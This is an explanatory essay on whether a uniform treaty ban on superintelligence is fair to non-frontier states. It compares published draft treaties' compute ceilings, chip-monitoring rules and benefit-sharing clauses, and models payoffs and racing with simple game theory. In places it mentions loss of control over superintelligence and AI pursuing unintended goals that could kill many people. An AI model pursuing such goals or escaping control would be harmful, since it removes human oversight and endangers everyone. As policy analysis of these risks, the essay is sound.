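# Is an equal ban on superintelligence fair to states without frontier AI?

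## What an equal ban would prohibit and what fairness could mean

An equal ban on superintelligence is a treaty that would forbid every state, including the leading ones, to build artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. No such treaty is in force, but campaigners and researchers have proposed several. If the United States and Mozambique both joined one, the same rules would apply to both. The United States, which has the world's largest AI industry and is the closest to superintelligence, would have to stop short of building it, but would keep its existing models, chips, data centres and researchers unless the treaty required otherwise. Mozambique, which has almost none of these, would give up a technology it had no near prospect of building and, depending on where the treaty drew its line, perhaps also the chance to catch up in less advanced AI. People who agree about the danger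 of superintelligence can still disagree about whether this is fair to Mozambique.

### What a ban would forbid

Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigners' definitions differ a little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, describes it in the preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* as AI that significantly outperforms all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference could matter a good deal in a treaty. A system might outperform every human at most tasks well before it did so at nearly all of them, so the lower threshold would forbid more.

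A frontier state is one that hosts developers of the most capable general AI models. At present, the frontier states are mainly the United States and China. All other states are non-frontier states, including rich ones such as Norway and poor ones such as Niger.

Inspectors can't measure a superintelligence before someone builds it, so people who draft treaties usually limit something they can count beforehand, the computation used to train a model. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates a training run's FLOP as six times the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty can set a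 training ceiling, an amount of computation above which it forbids new runs. Because the ceiling is a proxy for superintelligence, it also stops runs above the line that are meant only to produce a better medical or farming model. The term "permitted AI" refers to any AI that remains lawful.

### Who has asked for a ban

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Nearly the whole text is a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey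 Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

The text is so short that even people who signed it read it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The commentary *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* offers a narrower test, under which nobody may take an action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. That test would restrict almost nothing that a state without frontier AI does now or could soon do, but a ban that sets a low ceiling on training might restrict more.

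The Statement specifies neither a treaty nor an enforcer, but proposals made in 2026 supply some of these details. In June, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Each party would ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on its territory, and the parties could respond to attempts outside the group with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits, up to and including a ban, and pressed governments again in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further and called for a global moratorium on all frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society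 organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A bill that American lawmakers unveiled on 23 September would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but as a national law it would bind only one frontier state.

Governments have not agreed to such a ban. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for incidents, but "super intelligence" is the White House's new name for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury secretary described one further agreement in November, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on human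 control of AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, but none of the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is a ban. Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejects any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

### The same rule and a fair result

Suppose a town on soft ground forbids anyone to add a storey to a house. One family has a four-storey house and its neighbours have a bungalow. The rule is formally equal because it applies to both households in the same way. It is substantively fair if it divides its actual benefits and burdens justly, given where each household started. The family in the tall house keeps its upper floors, an arrangement known as grandfathering. The bungalow's owners may reasonably feel that the council has made a head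 start permanent. They may also welcome the rule if adding a storey to any house would bring down the whole street.

If the council instead forbids only buildings above ten storeys, in a town where none has more than four, the tall house keeps its lead for now, but the bungalow's owners can build to the same height and past it. A ban on superintelligence alone resembles this ten-storey limit, because no state has built superintelligence and every state may still work towards it. A training ceiling at or below the size of the leaders' past runs is much closer to the freeze. Both kinds of treaty are formally equal, so an argument about fairness is hard to assess unless it is clear which kind it is about.

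A tiered treaty, by contrast, sets different rules for different classes of state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, lets five recognised nuclear powers keep weapons that all other members renounce.

### Three questions inside the word "fair"

People who call a ban fair or unfair may be answering any of three questions, and a treaty can do well on one and badly on another.

*Is each state better off than it would otherwise be?* The answer depends on what the ban is compared with. If the alternative is an unrestricted race that may end in catastrophe, Mozambique shares the danger, has no control over the race and can expect only a small part of the profits, so a ban looks like a good deal. If the alternative is safe superintelligence that spreads cheaply around the world, the ban may deprive Mozambique of cures and growth that it needs more urgently than rich countries do.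 Compared with a treaty that combined the same prohibition with money or access for poorer states, a ban alone looks ungenerous. Someone with a single idea of justice can reach a different verdict in each case, and much of the disagreement is about what would happen without a ban.

The baseline also has to include the inequality that exists without any ban. Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that delegates at a July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies. A ban that does not exist cannot have caused that gap, so the question is whether a ban would narrow it, widen it or make it permanent.

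*Are the burdens and benefits justly divided?* A state can benefit from a ban and still object to its share of the burden, just as a poorer household can benefit from a flood wall and still object to paying half the price. The main benefit of a ban, a lower risk of catastrophe, reaches every state, and none can withhold it from another. The benefits of permitted AI are easier to withhold. Miotti describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models by the American company Anthropic, which then disabled both. This happened without a ban, but governments and firms abroad would have fewer alternatives in such a case if a treaty stopped them from training comparable models. The burdens are also uneven. A frontier state forgoes a large prize and has to restrain its own companies. A poorer state forgoes less in the near term, but it may have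 less to fall back on.

*Did each state have a say?* A government might agree with a rule and still resent having had no part in writing it. In September 2026 developing nations were asking for a greater role in shaping AI rules, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the UN carried by Dunya News. The evidence so far gives them some grounds. Nearly all the signatories whom Hardin lists for the 2025 Statement made their careers in North America or Europe. The poll that the institute published with the Statement surveyed only Americans, 64% of whom wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Statement's second condition requires public buy-in but doesn't specify whose, which leads to a separate dispute over who may end a ban.

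Miotti's scheme makes the fairness problem more acute, because its parties could sanction a state for breaking a rule it neither helped draft nor signed. Defenders can reply that a danger to everyone's life justifies restraint without everyone's consent, much as a neighbour needs no permission to stop a fire. That is a serious argument for enforcing the ban on outsiders, but it gives no reason to exclude them from drafting it.

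Forums for such a meeting exist. In July 2026, the UN opened a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva for governments, companies, academics and civil society, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reported. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The leaders want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They want this done "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. The signatories include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, but no leader from the United States, China or any country on the UN's list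 of the least developed.

### Non-frontier states in different positions

States without frontier AI have little else in common, and a ban would affect them in quite different ways.

Rich non-frontier states often have smaller AI industries of their own. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration on AI safety in November 2026 alongside companies including Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). A low training ceiling could hurt firms like Cohere and Mistral, which are trying to catch up with the leaders. But these countries also have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Miotti's case that a ban is enforceable rests partly on that bottleneck. The Netherlands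 could therefore be both a non-frontier state under the treaty and one of its indispensable enforcers. The United Arab Emirates has a different asset, a large AI data centre whose construction the Federation of American Scientists tracked using free satellite images.

Middle-income states, such as Kenya, South Africa, India and Brazil, probably have the most at stake in where a ban sets the limit. Some of them have the engineers, universities and domestic market to train substantial models within a decade or so. They have little control over the chip supply chain, and unlike the poorest countries, they could plausibly reach the limit. A treaty that banned only superintelligence would not affect their plans for years. A limit below today's leading models could stop them at a level that American and Chinese companies had already passed.

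For the least developed countries, the forty or so that the UN classes as poorest and most vulnerable, a limit on giant training runs forbids almost nothing they could do soon. Electricity, internet access, trained people and the price of using someone else's model matter more to them. Global Issues illustrated its report on the Geneva talks with a doctor in Mozambique explaining how nuclear technology helps treat cancer patients. Mozambique has no nuclear weapons programme to give up, and what it gains from nuclear technology depends on the lawful uses and on whether anyone helps pay for them. Permitted AI could work in much the same way, so a ban might restrict the poorest countries very little and still not benefit them.

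There are three competing views on whether an equal ban is fair. The first is that it is fair as it stands because it applies the same rule to everyone, requires the states closest to superintelligence to give up the most, and protects people who never had a vote on the race to build it. The second is that a ban wrongly closes off development, because states that grew rich and powerful without such a limit would impose it on those that have not. The third is that the prohibition itself is acceptable, but is fair only if it comes with benefit-sharing, which means deliberately transferring AI resources, access to AI systems or money from AI to other countries.

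## How two draft treaties treat leading states and all others

Which of these views is right depends partly on what a ban would contain, and two published drafts are detailed enough to check clause by clause. The longer one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. It has fifteen articles, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Miotti wrote the shorter one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), at the AI company Conjecture, three years before making the proposal described above. Both drafts set the training ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP for every state, but they differ considerably in what they would leave to the leading states and to all others.

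### Training and chip limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft regulates new training runs by size. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must first report its code, data and expected computation to the coalition's technical body, use only techniques on an approved list, and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴, no party may train a model or let anyone on its territory do so. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, so that nobody can turn an old model into a much stronger one.

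A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens of text needs about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the previous section's rule of thumb, just under the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, reports that about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

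The ceiling is therefore well below the size of training runs the leaders have already completed. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it this low because nobody can predict how large a run has to be before the model is dangerous, and because algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article II presumes that any unauthorised development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so enforcement doesn't depend on proving that aim. A health ministry that trained an oversized model without permission, even to read X-rays, would be in the same legal position as a company trying to build superintelligence.

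The ministry could ask for an exception, which can cover a run above the ceiling. The technical body may grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other uses that its director considers safe, but the United States and China could each veto one. The article does not give priority to poorer applicants or to problems that matter mostly to them, such as malaria, though it does not prevent the technical body from favouring them.

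Under the draft, any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s also has to be in a declared site that is open to monitoring. The H100 is an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

The 16-chip threshold for unmonitored clusters follows from the training limits. One H100 running at half its top speed in a low-precision number format performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small, lawful training runs but would find it impractical to exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling.

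Large data centres, such as an American company's building with 100,000 chips, would mostly stay where they are, under the same owners, with monitoring added. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. It would probably be more of a nuisance in a country with few data centres, and a state whose clusters were all small would need at least one suitable site to put them in. Sixteen H100s is about what a well-funded university lab has, according to MIRI, so the rule could reach a good university in Nairobi or São Paulo.

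### Models that already exist

The ceiling on new training doesn't apply to existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the number has surely grown since. The companies that own these models could keep running all of them and selling access, so an American company could keep earning money from a kind of model that a Brazilian company could no longer lawfully train.

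Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below the existing maximum. The treaty supports the idea of a low limit, but it also made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had. The MIRI draft is unusual by comparison because it doesn't require anyone to scrap old models.

People outside the leading states could also use many of these models, because developers have released the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could feasibly stop people from using them. The Brazilian company could adapt such a model with up to 10²² FLOP of further training without oversight, or up to 10²³ with approval.

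Kenya couldn't get a closed model this way. Under Article XIII, which covers the testing of new models, no party gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. This clause is mainly meant to stop parties from using the tests to get other people's technology, and it doesn't prevent a company from selling access abroad. But no other article gives a party the right to buy access, so Kenya's use of a leading American model would still depend on the owner and, as the export controls of 2026 showed, on the American government.

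How much the leaders would gain from keeping their models depends on when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues would let old models keep running partly because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI has advanced quickly since then. They also write that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, controls have to cover its use as well as its training. A late agreement might therefore lock in a larger lead than they had in mind, or take some of the leaders' best models out of service.

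The coalition may also lower the limits if better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous. A lower training limit would apply only to new runs, so a state that first became able to train at 10²⁴ FLOP after the change would face a tighter rule than a state that had finished a run of that size the year before.

### Chips, factories and research

Parties could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, and the technical body would track each sale. This might be an improvement for a member with some money and no chip industry, because American export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment have covered dozens of countries in recent years.

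Chip-making equipment gets no such presumption. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve each sale by consensus and weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule on the grounds that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for much longer. They are especially concerned that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

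That is a reasonable concern, but the rule divides states by what they own when it takes effect. Existing factories could keep operating under monitoring, while a newcomer would need the consent of two powers that already have chip industries. Some states outside the frontier would benefit too. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has two of the three companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Both countries would keep positions that other states would find hard to challenge.

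The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap should leave room to replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". Replacement helps states that already have chips, so a country with almost none would depend on the expansion, and the draft contains no rule for dividing that among states.

Article VIII extends the restrictions to research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. It would monitor controlled research, and no party could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The draft encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, which would remain lawful as long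 as it didn't advance general abilities.

Without these restrictions, the training ceiling would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of three each year. A model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years and about 4 × 10²¹ after five. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish the latter training run in three days.

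For a state short of chips, however, training with less computation is one of the few ways to catch up, and the draft restricts general-purpose research that would "dramatically reduce" the computation required. Whether a country could still reproduce chip-making techniques that others already use is less clear, because the article restricts "advancements" in fabrication and a country's first factory may or may not count as one.

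Leading states would bear a large burden too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, based on published lists of contributors from American and Chinese firms. Many of these staff would have to change their line of work. The companies would keep their existing models and methods.

### What a state gets for joining

Article I reserves for parties to the agreement any chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. By default, parties would block sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to anyone else. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in modern phones. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, although Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could block this too.

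A MIRI post on states outside the agreement adds bans on importing their AI services, and its author expects their existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. An outsider that tried to build superintelligence would also risk sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack.

These rules apply equally to every state outside the agreement, but the United States and China are unlikely ever to face them. The agreement begins with those two countries, and Scher and colleagues write that their "strategic interests must be accommodated". In practice, the penalty for staying out falls on non-frontier states. Mozambique would lose almost nothing by joining, but refusing could cut it off from chips it wanted for ordinary purposes.

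As a member, Mozambique could demand little in return. In the preamble to the draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties seek "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but no article obliges them to do so. The passage is modelled on the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, and a hypothetical timetable includes pooled resources that would spare countries the cost of fully independent programmes.

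MIRI's post offers more. It proposes access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical assistance and cost-sharing for lower-income countries. According to the post, small countries are the most likely to hesitate, because monitoring others is expensive relative to the size of their economies. The post's offers would matter a good deal if they were binding, but none is in the articles. One article does spare poorer members an expense by having members of the Executive Council pay the coalition's regular budget, all of which would at first come from the United States and China.

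MIRI's agreement has a sister version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same limits on training and unmonitored chips, and the same clause on access to other parties' models. Most of the differences favour non-frontier states:

- An international agency, in whose main assembly every party has a vote, replaces the council of two.
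- A developer has to report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. (The agency can extend this period.)
- Sales of chip-making equipment depend on the risk of diversion, without a veto for two particular powers.
- States may make voluntary contributions to help members build capacity, including for beneficial uses of safe AI.

The other draft treaty would give a poor member more of a say than the MIRI paper's version, but it limits research more broadly and requires every party to contribute to the budget, on a scale derived from the UN's. A poor member would pay little, but would still have no right to a share of the benefits.

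### Miotti's draft and the loss of existing models

Miotti's draft is much shorter and leaves many details to later negotiation, but one of its prohibitions is broader. Article II requires each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether civilian or military. No clause exempts models that already exist. Taken literally, the article would require OpenAI to shut down GPT-4 and every larger model it has made since, and governments to get rid of downloaded copies. The draft also bans human-level AI, however little computation it takes, and requires regulation of systems above 10²¹ FLOP. Developers of those systems would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

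This would remove the leaders' head start in models, but it would harm others too. A Kenyan business that relies on an American chatbot, or on a downloaded Chinese model above the ceiling, would lose it on the same day as the Americans and the Chinese. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing inequality by taking something from the better-off without giving it to anyone else. The burdens might be divided more evenly than under the MIRI draft, but with many states worse off.

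Miotti may not have meant to ban possession or use. The paper's abstract describes the main provision as a ban on development, and its summary of Article II mentions neither. If negotiators cut the words on deployment, transfer, possession and use, the draft would let the leaders keep their existing models, much as MIRI's does.

The rules on hardware are far lighter than MIRI's. States would have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and accept that others need to be able to verify the reports. They could build clusters of any size, sell chip-making equipment to anyone and supply chips to states outside the treaty. The draft doesn't restrict research either. Miotti expects algorithms to improve and would lower the ceiling over time to compensate, with a review at least once a year. A poorer state would be free to build a chip factory or look for cheaper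 ways to train models, if it could find the money and a willing seller. The leaders would keep all their chips, factories and researchers.

Under Article VII, each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on effective measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The article specifies no sum, recipient or deadline, and no one is responsible for deciding whether a party has done enough. A government might well comply by attending every meeting, even if it offered nothing. Poorer states could still cite the article in later negotiations, and the word "globally" appears to include countries that haven't joined.

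| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Stay in use, even above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training may not exceed 10²³ | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, parties must ban possession and use |
| Chips | Monitored sites for clusters above 16 H100s; presumed approval for sales between parties, presumed denial for outsiders | States report large concentrations; no limits on ownership or trade |
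| Chip-making equipment | Sales between parties need the Executive Council's consensus; presumed denial for outsiders | No specific rule |
| Research | Limits on general-purpose training methods, scattered training, chip design and chip-making; specific applications stay lawful | No limits; the ceiling falls as algorithms improve |
| Benefits | An aim in the preamble, with no duty to share | A duty to work in good faith on global distribution, with no amounts or deadlines |

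A government's preference between these drafts would depend on what it has and hopes to build. A country that mainly uses other people's models would do better under MIRI's draft, which leaves them running. A country with plans for a chip industry, or with good researchers and few chips, would have more freedom under Miotti's. The United States would lose its most capable models under Miotti's draft. It would keep them under MIRI's but could no longer freely improve its chips and training methods, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among their draft's drawbacks.

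*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes another approach, in which a coalition of countries that can't seriously compete in the race would deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. A treaty of this kind would forbid the same thing to the same states as the two drafts, but states without frontier AI would press the leading states to comply, rather than the other way around.

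"Equal ban" therefore describes one clause, which forbids superintelligence to everybody. Drafters could keep that clause and change who may keep using a large model, who may buy chipmaking machines, and who pays for the monitoring. For instance, they could add Miotti's article on benefits to the MIRI draft, or write MIRI's offers of computing time and technical help into that draft's articles, without allowing anyone a larger training run.

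## The view that an equal ban is already fair

Some supporters of a ban would welcome additions to it but deny that it needs them to be fair. They can argue that a ban protects every state and requires a sacrifice from those leading in AI. They can also point out that without a ban, one or two countries or companies might end up controlling superintelligence, which would create a wider gap than any that exists today. Campaigners mostly write about danger rather than fairness, but together their arguments make a strong case for a ban without additions.

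### A danger that poorer states can't keep out

Mozambique can stop a shipment of unsafe medicine at the port, but it could not on its own prevent a company in California or Hangzhou from losing control of a superintelligence, even though its people might die as a result. MIRI therefore regards the creation of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every state's national security, and Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in building it or in anyone else building it.

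Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, describe in more detail what poorer states have at stake. They cover more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore, and focus on AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, a lower threshold than superintelligence. They expect firms to use such AI to automate call centres and factories and bring the work home, undercutting the cheap labour on which many of these countries built their exports. It could also make civil wars deadlier and let autocrats watch people constantly in places where courts and civil society are often too weak to resist. People in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which may make them easier to manipulate, and models trained mainly on Western material could push local cultures aside.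 Finally, an AI system pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend could kill a great many people, or everyone.

Governments in these countries could do little about this on their own, according to Abungu and colleagues. Users could get round a block on a dangerous AI service with a virtual private network, as people in China get round the state firewall. A government that wanted to slow down the computers running the service might not know which data centre to target, and it could well be abroad. As of December 2024, the researchers knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society.

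However, most of these harms don't require superintelligence. A ban that left today's models running would not help a call-centre worker whose employer can already replace her with one. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments, rather than a ban. Their paper supports a ban most directly where it discusses mass death, which they call "particularly unjust" when technology that mainly benefits rich countries causes it in poorer ones.

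The same danger explains why supporters want to bind Mozambique as well as the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Exempting poorer states would also give a company that couldn't train its model in Texas a reason to build a data centre in an exempt country, whose people would then share the danger. These are good reasons to forbid superintelligence everywhere, but a treaty that also forbids much smaller training runs needs a further argument about how dangerous those runs are.

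### What the leading states would give up

Supporters can argue that a ban on superintelligence would mainly restrict the few states close to building it, just as a tax on private jets applies to everybody but only people with jets pay it. Besides the loss of the American lead, Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they warn that inspections could leak sensitive information. The states with the largest AI industries would bear most of these burdens.

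How much the leading states sacrifice depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reckless state might try to build superintelligence if it had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, and that building it would be "global suicide". A government that agreed with them would sign the treaty out of fear for its own people, and would lose nothing of value. The leading states therefore make a large sacrifice only if superintelligence would probably have gone well for them, and in that case the protection they offer everyone else is worth less. If the risk is somewhere in between, such as 15%, both the sacrifice and the protection still count for something.

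A state may also deserve little credit for ceasing to endanger other people. A driver who stops racing through a village loses time, but the villagers don't owe him anything for it. Supporters could answer that no treaty yet forbids the race to superintelligence, so a state that gives it up loses an option it had. But the same is true of the driver if the village has no speed limit, and the villagers still don't owe him anything.

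The states leading in AI would also have to sign, and Trump has said he plans to encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). If those states stayed out, a treaty would restrain only countries that weren't close to building superintelligence, and nobody could defend it on the grounds that the leading states had made a sacrifice.

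### Superintelligence in a few hands

If people did manage to control superintelligence, a poor state would have to live with whoever controlled it. Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build it, perhaps with government help, and think that one to ten people would control it.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, believes that power is already moving from states to a small number of companies and people. At a summit in Barbados in November, he warned of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He added that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. The summit called for talks on a common framework for testing, safeguards and independent evaluation, but didn't propose a ban.

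At the same summit, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of the sale. A small state can ask for that when a company wants its business. Some poorer states can also bargain with minerals. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals, and that South Africa tied its demand for a role in making the rules to Africa's mineral wealth. This leverage lasts as long as AI companies need customers and minerals, but someone who controlled superintelligence might need far less from other countries.

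A ban would leave much of today's inequality in place but prevent the larger inequality that superintelligence would create. Whether a limit on training would narrow or preserve the existing gap is partly an empirical question. Unlike the argument from catastrophe, the argument from inequality holds even if superintelligence is perfectly controllable, but it assumes that the owners would share little. If they supplied cheap medicine and energy to everyone, a poor state could fall much further behind the leaders and still be far better off than it is now.

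### When a ban leaves a poor state better off

A simple calculation can combine these possibilities. Take a poor state that can't build superintelligence itself, and measure its situation on a scale where 0 is life as it is now. Without a treaty, others race to build superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *C* the cost of that catastrophe to the state. With probability 1 − *p*, others build superintelligence safely and the state's payoff is *s*. On average, then, it can expect (1 − *p*)*s* − *pC* without a ban. If its payoff under a ban is *b*, the ban is better for it when

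*b* > (1 − *p*)*s* − *pC*.

With *p* at 0.15 and both *s* and *C* at 1, the right-hand side is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The catastrophe in this case is only as bad as safe superintelligence would be good, so it is a serious setback rather than the end of the country. For the ban to be better for the poor state, permitted AI and ordinary growth would have to bring it at least 70% of what safe superintelligence would have brought.

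If *C* is 10, the right-hand side falls to 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. The ban is then better even if the state gains nothing from it or becomes somewhat poorer. Supporters reason roughly this way, and extinction would presumably justify a much larger *C*.

For a country where many people lack electricity and die young, *s* might be as high as 3. If *C* is 1, the right-hand side is then 2.55 − 0.15 = 2.40, so the ban would have to deliver 80% of the gains from safe superintelligence. The AI it permits might well fall short of that, in which case the poor state would do better to risk the race.

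Safe superintelligence could also make the state worse off, for instance if machines replaced its exports and it received little in return. With *s* at −0.5 and *C* at 1, the right-hand side is about −0.58, so a ban that left the state no better or worse off than it is now would be better for it than no ban, even though the catastrophe is mild.

If the race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state is better off with a ban that leaves it exactly where it is now, as long as catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as safe superintelligence is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). A government that takes extinction seriously will usually judge catastrophe to be worse than that.

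The result depends on comparing the ban with an unrestricted race. Suppose the framework discussed in Barbados could cut the risk to 5% without a ban. With *s* at 1 and *C* at 10, the right-hand side would then be 0.45 instead of −0.65, and a ban that brought the state nothing would be worse than no ban. Scher and colleagues would reject this baseline, because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The calculation also assumes that the ban works. If a secret project might still succeed, *b* has to be lower.

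### Two powers deciding whether to race

The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which uses game theory to examine whether a moratorium could be in the self-interest of two rival superpowers, a frontrunner and a laggard. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement.

In their model, each power either races or pauses. Racing makes a power likelier to get superintelligence first, but if it wins that way there is a 15% chance that it loses control, with ruinous results for both. A power that wins after pausing keeps control. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of catastrophe against it. They also vary the frontrunner's lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The two powers can end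 up in any of four situations:

- *Safe Harmony*: catastrophe would be so costly that both pause.
- *Trust*: each prefers to pause if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race.
- *Subversion*: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.
- *Preemption*: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe.

If the powers are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), the outcome depends on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the value of a safe win. The formulas give Preemption if the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, Trust up to about 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony above that. If the frontrunner is instead so far ahead that it would almost certainly win, it pauses, but the laggard keeps racing unless the harm is at least 4.2 times the value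 of a safe win.

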